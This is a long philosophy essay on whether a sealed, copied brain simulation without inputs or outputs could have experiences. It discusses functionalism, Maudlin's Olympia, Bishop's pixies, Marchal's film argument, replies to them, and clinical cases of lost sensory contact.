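Describing inputs and outputs in bodily terms makes functionalism chauvinist. If outputs are movements of arms and legs, snakes have none, and neither would creatures that communicated by emitting magnetic fields. Describing inputs and outputs as signals in nerve cells excludes every machine. A functionalist could list the inputs and outputs of each species separately, but the list wouldn't explain what all creatures in pain have in common. It would also leave out creatures that might have existed but don't. Functionalists reject such lists when opponents use them to identify pain with a different brain state in each species.

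The alternative is to call the outputs "output 1", "output 2" and so on. A packing station that sends out eggs in boxes of two then has the same states as the drinks machine. Eggs arrive singly or in pairs. The station holds a single egg until another arrives, and if a pair arrives instead, it sends out a box and returns the spare. "Wanting a dime" and "holding no egg" are the same state under this description. Block's own example is a rich sheik who takes control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it so that its credits, debits and other financial quantities relate to one another as his own inputs, outputs and mental states do. Block takes it as given that the economy of Bolivia could not have a mind.

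Computationalists can partly answer the Bolivia example. The sheik may choose any economic quantity, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Nobody could change that derivative without changing the balance of payments, so it isn't a separate part of the economy and would fail Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own region. But the sheik could meet the requirement by setting up billions of bank accounts that respond to one another as neurons do. Computationalists would then have to accept the result, as many would.

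Block also argues that no physical description of inputs and outputs could cover all minds and nothing else. He imagines someone so badly burned that they communicate best by brain waves, with an exciting thought for a dot in Morse code and a dull thought for a dash. This person's brain has become part of the output device. Functionalists say that the physical states behind a given mental state have nothing physical in common across all possible creatures. If such states can be part of an output device, then outputs must have nothing physical in common across all possible creatures either. Block doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but thinks it puts the burden of proof on functionalists.

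The dilemma weakens the case for excluding the copied brain. A bodily description of inputs and outputs rules out the copy, which has no tooth or jaw. But it also rules out the magnetic creatures, so failing to fit it is poor evidence that something feels nothing. Under an abstract description, the copy qualifies, with its sensory neurons as inputs and its motor neurons as outputs, but Bolivia may too.

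### Real behaviour or any outputs

A functionalist can accept some chauvinism and insist on real behaviour. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates this option from computationalism. Bare functionalism is functionalism without the further claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. A bare functionalist can therefore agree with Searle that a computer model of an oven cooks no turkey, and can require real behaviour, rather than a simulation of it, before accepting that something has a mind.

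A computational functionalist accepts any inputs I₁ to Iᵢ and outputs O₁ to Oⱼ, as long as the right computational relations hold between them. Chandaria and colleagues accordingly mention data as an alternative to sensory input and printouts as an alternative to behaviour. Schwitzgebel's third position, digital computational functionalism, adds that the computation must be digital, but this doesn't affect whether a system may be sealed.

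The computational functionalist can say that the copy has a toothache. Its sensory neurons are silent and its motor neurons drive nothing, but the relations between them are the same as in the original brain. Adding a simulated jaw with a bad tooth would give it a steady supply of inputs, as the simulated room does for the brain inside it.

A bare functionalist who insists on concrete effects seems to have to deny that the copy has a toothache. Schwitzgebel compares pain with poison. Something that has no tendency to sicken anyone isn't a poison, and on this view something with no tendency to produce screams, protests and avoidance isn't pain. But a tendency can exist without producing its effect. Arsenic in a locked cabinet is still poisonous, because it would sicken anyone who swallowed it. Similarly, one could say that the copy would groan if someone connected it to a body.

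David Armstrong held a view of this kind, on which a mental state is a state apt for bringing about certain behaviour. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that this view gives brains too many mental states. Suppose surgeons disconnect the brain of a sane man, Joe, from his body and reconnect it differently, so that it makes his body behave as if he were insane. Nothing in his brain has changed, so Joe hasn't gone mad, yet his brain must have had the power to produce insane behaviour all along. The copy could similarly make a body groan with one set of connections and giggle with another. It would make a body groan if *properly* connected, but the theory includes no standard for which connections are proper.

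Lewis later answered that a state is pain if it normally plays the role of pain in the creature's population. Joe is human, so what counts is how such brain states normally work in humans. The copy then has a toothache if it belongs to the human population. If it is the only member of its own population, no state normally plays the role, so it has no toothache. Pelczar objects with the case of a totally paralysed person, exactly like an ordinary one inside, who is formed by a chance collision of atoms. Lewis's theory implies that this person has no beliefs or desires, because there is no population of connected people to compare them with. It's hard to believe that having a mind depends on other people in this way, either for the paralysed person or for the copy.

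### Chess that nobody sees

These theories require a whole creature to have the right inputs and outputs. A creature could meet this requirement and still contain processes unrelated to either. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley discuss such processes in *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003). A virtual machine is a machine made of software, such as a word processor or a chess program. It depends on hardware, but people explain what it does in terms of its own parts, such as paragraphs or bishops. Sloman and Chrisley think of a mind as a virtual machine in which many processes run at once and affect one another, so a toothache and a feeling of hunger can be separate states.

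They distinguish two versions of this view. The restricted version requires every inner state to be causally linked, perhaps very indirectly, to the system's inputs and outputs, while the unrestricted version has no such requirement.

One of their examples is a subsystem that plays chess against itself forever. It could be inside a robot that cleans floors. When white's bishop threatens black's queen, black moves the queen away, but this has no effect on how clean the floor gets. On the unrestricted version, the threat is as real as anything else in the robot. It explains why the queen moved, and if someone had removed the bishop from the robot's memory, black would have played differently.

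Another example, a record that nothing reads, may be a halfway case. If the robot's camera adds an entry whenever a cat walks past, the record is linked to the input but not to the output, so a compiler might delete it as dead code.

The flood that fitted the definition of pain is a reason to worry about the unrestricted version, because if nothing ties inner states to inputs and outputs, almost anything might qualify. In the chess example, the inner relations themselves exclude much of what would otherwise qualify. A flood can match a pattern of four causal links, but it can't match 64 squares and six kinds of piece, with a rule for how each piece may move in every position. Chalmers offers this defence for automata whose states have many parts.

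One difficulty for the restricted version is defining what counts as a link. Suppose the chess games share a processor with the program that steers the robot, and the wheels turn a millisecond late when black's move takes longer to compute. Taken literally, the chess now has a link to the output, so the restricted version has to include it. Requiring the behaviour to depend on what happens in the game, and not just on how much computation the game takes, would not exclude it. Difficult positions take more computation than easy ones, so the delay does depend on what happens in the game.

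One objection to disconnected processes is that natural selection would not produce them, since they use energy and bring no benefit. Sloman and Chrisley don't think this rules them out. Evolution leaves many useless by-products of useful things, such as the red colour of blood, and a process could also start out useful and lose its connections later. An engineer could also build the chess-playing robot, so the objection concerns which minds have evolved rather than what a mind is.

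Detecting such a process is a more serious problem, which Sloman and Chrisley also discuss. An investigator could learn nothing about it from the robot's behaviour, except perhaps that a wheel turns late. Measuring the circuits would produce an enormous list of voltages, from which the investigator would have to work out what program was running. Someone who had never heard of chess might never work out that some of the voltages represented bishops. This difficulty isn't evidence against the existence of the games, since the robot's designer could know all about them. But brains come with no design documents, so anyone who claims to have found a disconnected process in one needs unusually good evidence.

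On the restricted version, the copy has no mental states, because none of its states is linked to anything outside the box. The unrestricted version allows the copy to have a toothache, but doesn't imply that it has one without a further account of which inner relations make a state pain. The chess games differ from the box because they are disconnected parts of a robot that is otherwise connected to the world. If some of a system's mental states can be disconnected, it doesn't follow that all of them can be. A critic could say that disconnected states count as mental only because they belong to a system that has other, connected ones. This isn't very convincing for the chess games, which would go on in exactly the same way if someone threw the rest of the robot away.

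### Pelczar's surfaces

Pelczar holds that a system with the same input-output properties as a human brain has the same mind, whatever internal machinery supports those properties. On this view, even a giant table of stored answers would have that mind if it had the same input-output properties.

Pelczar offers two arguments that cognition is a matter of a brain's input-output properties. Cognition here covers beliefs, desires and intelligence, but not conscious experience. The first argument is that beliefs and desires are whatever is directly responsible for the behaviour that people take as evidence of them, and that a brain's input-output properties are directly responsible for that behaviour. The second is that evolution selected brains for cognition, and selected them for how they make bodies respond to stimuli, so cognition and these input-output properties must be the same thing.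 On this argument, inner wiring affected selection only through its effect on the responses.

Pelczar acknowledges that an opponent could accept much of this and still say that cognition also requires the right wiring. In reply, Pelczar goes through the reasons people give for this requirement. One is that a thinking system has to be reasonably efficient, which a giant table is not. Pelczar answers that warm-blooded animals use more energy to keep a suitable temperature than cold-blooded ones do, but nobody concludes that warm-blooded animals don't regulate their temperature.

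The first argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who answers "four" when asked "What is two plus two?" has a tendency to give that answer, and the tendency is an input-output property. But something in the brain also produced the answer on this occasion, and it seems a better candidate for the direct cause than the tendency.

Pelczar's view conflicts directly with the unrestricted version of Sloman and Chrisley's. Suppose a part X deep in someone's brain is in one state when the person believes that it will rain, and in another when the person believes that it won't. A surgeon switches X from the second state to the first, and at the same instant alters its connections so that the switch affects nothing else. According to Pelczar, this doesn't change the person's belief. X used to vary with the belief, just as a wooden rod fixed to a magnet turns whenever the magnet spins and generates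 an electrical field. If the rod comes loose, turning it generates no field. By this reasoning, the floor-cleaning robot has no thoughts about chess.

One might expect someone who puts the whole of cognition into inputs and outputs to deny that a sealed brain could think. Pelczar says that it could. A brain's input surface consists of its sensory neurons and its output surface of its motor neurons, and these exist whether or not a body is attached, just as a radio has an antenna even if there are no signals. What matters is how the output surface depends on the input surface. Pelczar prefers to express this with conditional probabilities:

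Pr(output surface in state Sₒ a moment from now | input surface in state Sᵢ now, and the brain survives) = x,

where x is suitably high. A brain could have such properties, together with the present states of its surfaces, even if it were the only thing in existence. Pelczar calls them perimetric properties. A brain in a vat has the same ones as an identical brain in a body, and therefore the same beliefs.

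The copy passes this test. If someone activated its sensory neurons in the pattern that the question "Does anything hurt?" would produce, its motor neurons would take up the pattern for "Yes, my tooth". So it believes that it has a toothache. That doesn't settle whether it feels one, because Pelczar holds that the laws of nature connect experience with input-output properties, not that the two are identical. He argues for this connection using Chalmers's switching argument, with a table of answers in place of the silicon circuit. This version works only if swapping neurons for a table leaves the person's beliefs unchanged, which anyone who thinks that beliefs need the right wiring can deny.

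The verdict also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical structure that identifies each state of a system only by the outputs that would follow each possible series of inputs. This structure is the same for any two systems that behave alike, just as all machines with the same input-output relation implement the same simpler automaton.

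If we draw the boundary at the wall of the sealed box, there are no outputs to distinguish one state from another. All the states then have the same future behaviour, so the structure shrinks to a single state, which is too simple to include a toothache. If we draw the boundary around the simulated brain instead, at its sensory and motor neurons, the structure is as rich as the original person's.

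For a copied human brain, the second boundary is the natural choice, because we know where such a brain would meet a body. This is less clear in other cases. Pelczar imagines an abandoned spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, with no sign of what bodies they once controlled, and concedes that we couldn't say anything definite about what they were thinking. The chess-playing subsystem never had anything like senses or muscles, so it has no surface on which a humanlike pattern of responses could depend. Pelczar's theory therefore gives no reason to think that it believes anything, however well it plays.

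## Fixed inputs, recordings and machinery that is never used

According to Pelczar, the copied brain's belief that it has a toothache depends on how its motor neurons would respond to a question that nobody will ever ask. Chalmers's counterfactual condition also concerns circumstances that never arise. Beliefs may depend on such circumstances, since people keep most of their beliefs while doing nothing about them. It is harder to see how the toothache itself could, since it starts and stops at particular times. The pain would have to depend on what the box would have done with other inputs, even if everything that actually happens in the box stayed the same.

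### Deleting the unused branches

Bishop uses this difficulty to argue against computationalism. He starts from the fact that Turing's wheel follows a single path once its input is fixed. If we write the wheel's rules as a tree that branches every second depending on the lever, there are 64 paths over seven seconds. In the run described earlier, the lever was off in second 1, so we can delete the branch for "on" and have the wheel move to q2 regardless. That removes 32 paths without changing the actual run. Deleting the unused branch in second 2 leaves 16. After six deletions, only the path q1 q2 q3 q3 q3 q1 q2 is left, and a counter can match it under Putnam's mapping.

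Bishop applies this to a robot, R1, whose program supposedly gives it experiences. R1 looks at a red square the whole time and keeps reporting the square's colour. A second robot, R2, gets the same series of states from a counter or a rock whose states have been suitably labelled. The counterfactual condition implies that R1 sees red and R2 sees nothing, because only R1 would have responded correctly to a different square.

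Bishop then turns R1 into R2 by deleting one unused branch at a time. If R1 has a bright experience of red and R2 has none, the experience must fade or stop at one of these deletions. But each deletion removes only instructions the robot was never going to use, and the robot does exactly the same things afterwards. Bishop finds it implausible that such a deletion could affect the robot's experience, and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. Since nearly any object could replace the counter, there would be conscious minds in nearly everything. In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop calls these minds pixies and treats them as a reason to reject computationalism.

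The argument adapts one that Chalmers uses to defend computationalism in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips, one by one. If the person's experience faded along the way, at some stage they would see a pale pink but sincerely insist that it was bright red. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

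Chalmers rejects Bishop's version. Replacing a neuron with a chip that does the same job preserves how the person would respond to every input, whereas the deletions leave a robot that goes through the same fixed sequence whatever its input. If someone swapped the red square for a green one, R2 would still say "red". So the deletions gradually destroy the organisation that he thinks experience depends on.

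Bishop replies that losing sensitivity to input can't matter in itself. The robot's camera stores each image in a part of its memory called a frame store, and the program reads it from there. Suppose the link between the camera and the frame store breaks, leaving a red square in the frame store permanently. R1 will now report a red square whatever is in front of it. But its program is unchanged and still reads the same numbers, so its experience should be unchanged too, as in a hallucination of red.

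This seems right about the broken link, but it doesn't justify the deletions. The break cuts the robot off from the world but leaves every branch of the program in place. If someone wrote a green square into the frame store by hand, R1 would report green, and R2 would not. So the example shows that experience could survive without sensitivity to the outside world, but not that it could survive without the program's sensitivity to its own data. The example also helps defenders of sealed minds, because a robot that gets no information from its camera is close to being a sealed box.

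A robot without its unused branches also differs from a rock. The stripped robot still has an image in one part of its memory and the word "red" in another, while the rock has only labels. The robot may also still calculate one from the other, because deleting branches doesn't affect ordinary arithmetic. A computationalist who thinks of a mind as a combinatorial-state automaton could therefore say that the stripped robot sees red and the rock doesn't. To get from the robot to the rock, Bishop would also have to replace the calculations with stored results, which would remove something the robot actually does.

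A computationalist could instead argue that unused branches matter to experience. Ron Chrisley suggests a reason in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a talk about Bishop's argument. On his account, experience involves expectations, which are dispositions to produce the state corresponding to the sensation one would have after a particular action. For example, seeing the square might involve expecting it to shift to the left if one turned to the right. Deleting the robot's instructions for that case would remove the expectation, and so change the experience, even if the robot never turned. Chrisley accepts that, if computationalism is true, scientists will not find the physical correlates of an experience by looking only at what is happening at the time.

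### Maudlin's lazy machine

The philosopher Tim Maudlin had published a similar argument much earlier, and it doesn't need Putnam's mapping. Klein (2019) points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes suitable counterfactual conditions stop rocks from running every program. Maudlin argues against the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious.

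Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that computationalists are committed to three claims that can't all be true:

- **Activity:** if two physical systems do exactly the same things over a period, they have the same experiences during that period.
- **Sufficiency:** for any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program and a starting tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has the experience.
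- **Necessity:** a system has the experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.

Maudlin asks how little a machine can physically do while still running the program. His argument doesn't rely on unusual materials or speeds. He can't understand how water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but he finds it no easier to understand how neurons could. A machine might also run one step every thousand years and sit disassembled between steps, but he sees no way to turn that into a serious objection.

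Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara, which runs the program in an ordinary way. He imagines Klara as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for the other. A run may visit the troughs in a complicated order, so Maudlin rearranges them into the order in which this particular run visits them. Where the run returns to a trough, he adds another further along and connects the two with a pipe, so that they count as one place on the tape. Klara needs only a map of the new arrangement to run the program as before.

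Then he builds a much simpler machine, Olympia, to do the same work. An arm with a hose travels along the row once. The hose fills each trough that Klara would have filled. The arm knocks a rod to open the drain of each trough that Klara would have emptied, and a barrier keeps water out of those that Klara would have left alone.

Suppose Klara runs a very simple program that fills every empty trough and empties every full one. Maudlin's method would set up the arm for one arrangement of water, shown here as the planned run.

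| | Trough 1 | Trough 2 | Trough 3 | Trough 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run: water at the start | full | empty | empty | full |
| Klara | empties | fills | fills | empties |
| Arm | empties | fills | fills | empties |
| Another run: water at the start | full | full | empty | full |
| Klara | empties | empties | fills | empties |
| Arm | empties | pours water into a full trough | fills | empties |

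The arm goes wrong at trough 2 of the other run because the water does not affect what it does. At best it computes a constant function, which gives the same result for any input. A computationalist can hardly say that computing a constant function is enough for a toothache, so the arm alone does not threaten computationalism.

Maudlin next adds the missing sensitivity without adding any activity to the planned run. The example needs five more copies of Klara, one beside each trough and one to carry on after the arm reaches the end. A block of wood between its gears holds each copy in the state that Klara would have reached at that point. Each trough also gets a float, which a latch holds at the water level expected in the planned run. When the arm arrives, it releases the latch. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still. If not, the float moves and pulls a chain that removes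 the block, and that copy of Klara takes over while another chain stops the arm. In the other run, the float at trough 2 would rise and release the second copy, which would drain the trough as the program requires.

Finally, Maudlin defines Olympia as being in a given state if a released copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough that corresponds to it. Every rule of the program now holds for Olympia, including rules that the planned run never uses.

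During the planned run, however, no float moves and no gear turns. Olympia is running the program, so by the sufficiency claim it has a toothache. The arm without the copies performs no nontrivial computation, so by the necessity claim it has no toothache. But the same things happen in both cases, so by the activity claim either both have a toothache or neither does.

### A second block and a rusty chain

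A computationalist might reply that the activity does differ, because different things would have happened if the water had been different. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine, where a ball launched in exactly the same way takes the same path every time. Removing pins that this ball never touches might change the path of a ball launched differently, but it doesn't change this ball's path or how a physicist would explain it.

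Two further versions of the story make the extra machinery harder to defend. In one, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy, without touching anything. The gears would jam if a float ever released that copy, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache should be gone, even though the metal never affects anything. In the other, the chains slowly rust over many runs. Once they are too weak to pull out the blocks, the arm's journey should no longer produce a toothache.

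Maudlin also applies the point to brains. He imagines a device that records the firing of every neuron, and two recordings of one person that match exactly. Researchers would naturally conclude that the person had the same experience both times. But if someone had cut a connection between two silent neurons in the meantime, a computationalist would have to consider whether the person was conscious only the first time.

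Computationalists can easily answer the case of a brain with one connection missing. Many different programs could suffice for the same experience, as Maudlin allows, and that brain may run one of them. This answer is harder to give if a great many silent connections are cut. It doesn't help with Olympia, because the pieces of metal disable every copy of Klara at once.

Maudlin also does not think that computationalists can easily avoid his objection by limiting their claim to intelligence or understanding, which seem to depend more on dispositions than a toothache does. On that view, if Olympia's program solved a problem, the arm would solve it intelligently with the metal out of the way and stupidly with the metal in place, even though its movements would be exactly the same.

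He concludes that running the right program is not sufficient for any kind of mind, though it may still be necessary. He allows that a silicon brain, or one made of water pipes, could be conscious, because its parts would act on one another as neurons do, while Olympia's frozen copies don't act on anything.

### Filming a brain and projecting the film

In 1988, the year before Maudlin's article appeared, Bruno Marchal published a related argument about recordings in French. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a mailing-list post from 2005, describes Marchal's argument as an independent discovery. Standish (2016) goes through the argument in English in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*.

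Marchal imagines an artificial brain made of many small units in a glass plate. They send each other light instead of electrical signals, so a camera can film all their activity. After filming a conscious episode, someone cuts some of the connections and projects the film onto the plate. Light from the film makes each unit do what the missing signals would have made it do. Eventually the film produces all the activity, and the units no longer affect one another.

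If the experience depends only on the sequence of physical states, it should still occur. But neither the plate nor the light shining through the film contributes anything now, so one could remove the plate and turn off the lamp, leaving only a strip of film moving through a dark projector. Since motion is relative, a film moving past a stationary observer is no different from an observer moving past a stationary film. Whether there is a conscious experience would then depend on whether someone is moving past the film, which is absurd. Marchal concludes that computationalism is incompatible with the view that experience depends on physical activity, and uses this in a larger argument about a program that runs all programs.

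The film argument seems weaker than Olympia at the point where the projector takes over. In Olympia, the arm does the same things with and without the frozen copies. In the film argument, a unit that receives light from the projector is caused to act differently from one that receives light from its neighbour, even if it ends up in the same state. Someone who thinks that experience depends on physical activity can count the causes of each event as part of that activity, and say that the experience ends when the connections between units do.

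Maudlin makes much the same point about a story by Arnold Zuboff in which people scatter the neurons of a brain across the universe and attach a cartridge to each one, making it fire exactly when it would have in the intact brain. Maudlin says this shouldn't trouble a computationalist. If neuron A used to make neuron B fire, B would have stayed silent without A. With a cartridge attached, B fires whatever A does. The projector acts as a cartridge for every unit in the glass plate.

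Another objection, from Standish, is that the film exists only because the original episode took place, and playing it back neither changes that episode nor attaches the experience to a new time and place. On this view, a replay doesn't produce a second toothache.

### Counting the parts that stay idle

Anyone who keeps Chalmers's condition has to give up the activity claim. On this view, what a machine computes depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, so idle machinery can affect whether there is a mind. The pieces of metal between Klara's gears change what Olympia would have done, so they may end its toothache.

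*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) presents a general objection to computationalism, which is that computation depends on what could have happened, whereas consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Requiring the right counterfactual conditions might explain why a videotape of someone's life has no mind, but it wouldn't answer this objection. Computationalists would still need to explain how an experience such as pain can depend on what a system could do.

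The same review reports an argument from the philosopher Colin Klein that anaesthetics presumably work by silencing neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This fits the idea that experience depends on activity, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because an ordinary anaesthetic changes both what the brain does and what it is disposed to do. Only a drug that disabled nothing but silent neurons could show which of the two matters.

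Not everyone shares the intuition that idle parts are irrelevant. Integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by a physical system's causal structure, treats inactive elements as relevant too. The review also notes that a zero in an artificial neural network carries information, as does a unit that doesn't fire. This makes it more plausible that silent neurons contribute to experience, but it gives less support to the idea that Klara's copies do, because a network typically uses its zeros in the next calculation, while nothing uses a frozen copy of Klara during the planned run.

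Standish considers defending the activity claim with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the alternatives to an event happen in other branches. The copies of Klara would then run in some of those branches. But they would still be idle in the branch with the toothache, and it is no easier to see how gears turning in another branch could produce pain in this one than how idle gears could.

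### Multiplying by zero

Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with a particular execution of it. Suppose a machine multiplies numbers represented by water levels, with an empty tank standing for zero. If one of the numbers is always zero, the machine only needs to knock out stoppers and drain tanks. It is still a multiplying machine because it has other equipment that would handle other numbers. That equipment is never used, so an observer might think the machine computes a constant function.

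Maudlin's reasoning would apply here too, because the draining is the same with or without the unused equipment, but only the machine with the equipment runs a multiplication program. Yet nobody concludes that machines can't multiply. Hardcastle says that multiplying two particular numbers depends only on what happens at the time, while running a multiplication program also depends on what would happen with other numbers. In the same way, having a particular experience depends only on current activity, but being a conscious system requires the capacity for other experiences in other circumstances.

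This removes the contradiction but gives up the necessity claim. Hardcastle accepts that Olympia's arm, without the copies of Klara, has the experience but is not a conscious system. On this view, if wind briefly blew the leaves in a garden into a pattern that matched someone's brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have that person's experience. Bishop considers this sort of result absurd enough to refute computationalism, so in answering Maudlin, Hardcastle accepts much of what Bishop needs for his argument.

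The comparison with multiplication also leaves out the activity claim, which Maudlin needs only for experiences, so machines that multiply don't refute him. It seems strange that unused equipment should determine whether something hurts, but not that it should help to determine which program a machine is running, since "running a multiplication program" describes what the machine can do.

### Counting only the parts that do something

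Another response is to deny that Olympia runs the program in the way that matters. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, sums up the conflict: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." One thing supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. Klein's solution is to make computing depend on activity too. On a dispositional theory of implementation, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, and no extra structure is needed.

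Fragility, an everyday disposition, shows why this might help. A glass wrapped in padding is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it, because fragility belongs to the glass and not to the padding. Similarly, a piece of metal that would jam a gear doesn't change the gear itself. When Klara runs, its gears exercise their own dispositions to push one another, whereas Olympia's arm exercises only a disposition to move along and knock into things, with or without the frozen copies.

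In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein classifies Olympia differently from Klara. Turing had described oracle machines, or O-machines, which are Turing machines that can get answers from a source outside their own rules, without working them out. Klein thinks that a machine that merely reproduces a planned series of changes belongs with these, even if it would have behaved like a Turing machine in other circumstances. He classifies a machine by asking where one could intervene on its basic operations. He holds that Olympia does compute, but that what is true of it doesn't undermine arguments about Turing machines. This narrows the sufficiency claim, so that the right program is enough for a mind only if the machine carries out its steps in the right way.

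Gary Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's rescue fails. Bartlett finds it very plausible that nothing computes unless it is sensitive to input, because otherwise rocks and pails of water would count as computing. But a computationalist who accepts this requirement faces Maudlin's and Bishop's arguments, and if Bartlett is right about Klein, a dispositional theory doesn't let them satisfy the requirement and keep the activity claim too.

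*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) has a more recent version of the idea that only working parts count. It holds that a counterfactual matters only if the part responsible for it is active in producing the present state. In one of its examples, a machine reads and rewrites a memory register at every step, so it matters what would happen if the register held another value. Klara's frozen copies don't count, because removing them wouldn't change the run. A film of a brain fails for a different reason, since changing one frame doesn't change the later ones.

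This rule is attractive because it excludes both the film and Olympia, but it is hard to apply to programs that handle different cases with different instructions. Suppose Bishop's robot keeps the colour of the square in a register, reads it at every step, and then uses one set of instructions for red and another for green. The register is active, but the instructions for green are idle. If someone deletes them, changing the register to "green" no longer produces the right result. So either the idle instructions count, or the register's response to "green" doesn't. The problem is less serious for brains and artificial neural networks to the extent that the same parts handle many different inputs.

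### A sealed machine and its recording

Bishop and Maudlin argue against computationalism in general. Bishop's robot R1 has a working camera for most of the story, and a version of Maudlin's Olympia could write an English sentence. Someone who accepts their arguments therefore has no special reason to doubt minds without input or output, since running a program wouldn't be enough to give a talking robot a mind either.

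The replies matter more for the sealed box, because they disagree about recordings. Once the lid is closed, everything the simulated brain does follows from its starting state, so its builders could record its memory at every step. They could then seal a second box that writes the recorded contents into its own memory step by step, without calculating anything. Neither box receives input or delivers output, and the two memories go through exactly the same states.

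Chalmers's condition distinguishes these boxes, even though no outside signal can reach either of them, because it also covers changes to internal states. If someone altered one simulated neuron in the first box, the neurons connected to it would respond, whereas in the second box the next recorded state would overwrite the change. So a computationalist who accepts the condition can say that the first box contains a mind and the second doesn't. Someone who counts only working parts can say the same, provided that the simulated neurons are among them. On Hardcastle's view, the recording would have the same experiences as the simulation.

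A third box, a digital version of Olympia, could combine the recording with frozen copies of the simulation that would take over if a memory cell held the wrong value. It may well satisfy the counterfactual condition, and anyone who thinks idle parts matter may have to accept that it has a mind. If only working parts matter, there is no more reason to attribute a mind to this box than to the second.

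Standish mentions that one could avoid Maudlin's argument by supposing that a computation is conscious only if it receives input from an environment that isn't itself computational. Programs without input would then never be conscious, which would directly rule out consciousness in the sealed box. People sometimes compare such programs to dreaming, but Standish says real dreams are no counterexample, because a dreaming brain processes random noise from its own synapses.

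But that noise comes from inside the brain. If it counts as input, the builders could put a small radioactive source in the box and let its decays disturb the simulated neurons. The box would then meet the requirement with no cable through its wall. If the disturbances were tiny, the simulated brain might have almost the same thoughts as before, and it is unclear why those thoughts should be conscious only when the source is there.

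## Brains without input or output

A rule that a process must have input to be conscious has to account for people who receive hardly any. Chalmers counts stimulation of the brain's sensory areas as the input for someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed.

Such a person currently receives no input, or a single unchanging "null" input, but stimulating the optic nerve or the visual cortex would change the person's state in complicated ways. Chalmers says that counting this stimulation as the input, instead of light, "simply moves the boundary inward". We can treat outputs similarly. In his view, this sensitivity to stimulation, which a wind-up toy lacks, shows that there is a mind.

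Brains accept input at this inner boundary. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) report in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* that direct stimulation of the cortex can make people see, hear or feel things without any signal from the sense organs.

### Whether every sealed process has inputs

The same defence works for the copied brain in the sealed box, which would also respond if somebody stimulated its simulated visual cortex. They would have to get past the lid to do so, just as they would have to get past a paralysed person's skull to stimulate the brain inside.

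The second premise of the argument against sealed minds, that a sealed process has neither inputs nor outputs, can therefore mean two things. It may mean that nothing enters or leaves while the process runs. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the process computes nothing in particular. The first premise is about how outputs depend on inputs, and this dependence can exist when no input arrives, as it does in a calculator that nobody is using. The second premise may instead mean that the process couldn't respond to any input. The conclusion would then follow, but the premise is false of the box for the same reason it is false of the paralysed person.

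If we can draw the boundary anywhere, however, any process whose parts affect one another has inputs. A clock has inputs, for example, if we draw the boundary around a single cog, because the previous cog pushes it. Hardly anything would then be sealed, so the second premise would apply to almost nothing.

A critic could allow the boundary to move only to places where signals from the world once arrived. The paralysed person's visual cortex would qualify, and arguably so would the copy's, because the copied brain had eyes. But the visual cortex of someone born without working senses would not qualify, and it would be odd if that person's thoughts needed a completely different explanation.

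*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* proposes describing a system without relying on a single boundary, by how every relevant intervention, internal or external, would change every relevant measurement, internal or external. For example, one might disturb a loop in the visual system and measure how this affects later perception. Theories of consciousness have to specify which interventions are relevant. A clock also responds when someone pushes a cog, but in far fewer and simpler ways than a brain. If this is the right way to describe minds, knowing whether a process has inputs tells us very little about it.

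### From dreams to organoids

Real brains can lose contact with the world to different degrees. The table lists some cases, roughly in order of how much contact is lost and how permanent the loss is.

| Case | Sensory input | Control of muscles | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming | mostly blocked | mostly blocked | after waking |
| Locked-in syndrome | can be intact | eye movements at most | while the eyes can move |
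| Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | greatly reduced | none at the worst stage | sometimes, after recovery |
| Hemisphere disconnected by surgery | none, or only smell | none | never |
| Whole brain outside the body | none | none | never |
| Brain organoid | none, now or in the past | none | never |

In a dreaming brain, the connections are intact but temporarily out of use. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem cuts almost all the nerve fibres that control movement. Patients can usually still blink and move their eyes vertically, which lets them communicate. Some lose even these movements, but Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that these patients remain conscious.

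Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, comes closer to Chalmers's example. In rare severe cases it paralyses people completely and blocks many of their sensory nerves. They can appear brain-dead, although electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, shows normal waking patterns or slight slowing. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while completely paralysed. Bayne and colleagues also mention a conscious patient who had lost sight, hearing, touch and movement through a combination of conditions.

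These cases are strong evidence that consciousness doesn't require behaviour, and fairly strong evidence that it can continue with very little input. But all these brains either had kept some connection to the world or could regain one.

### Why report cannot detect an island

Bayne and colleagues ask whether consciousness could exist without input or output. They call a conscious process an *island of awareness* if sensory input from the body or the world doesn't shape it and movement can't express it.

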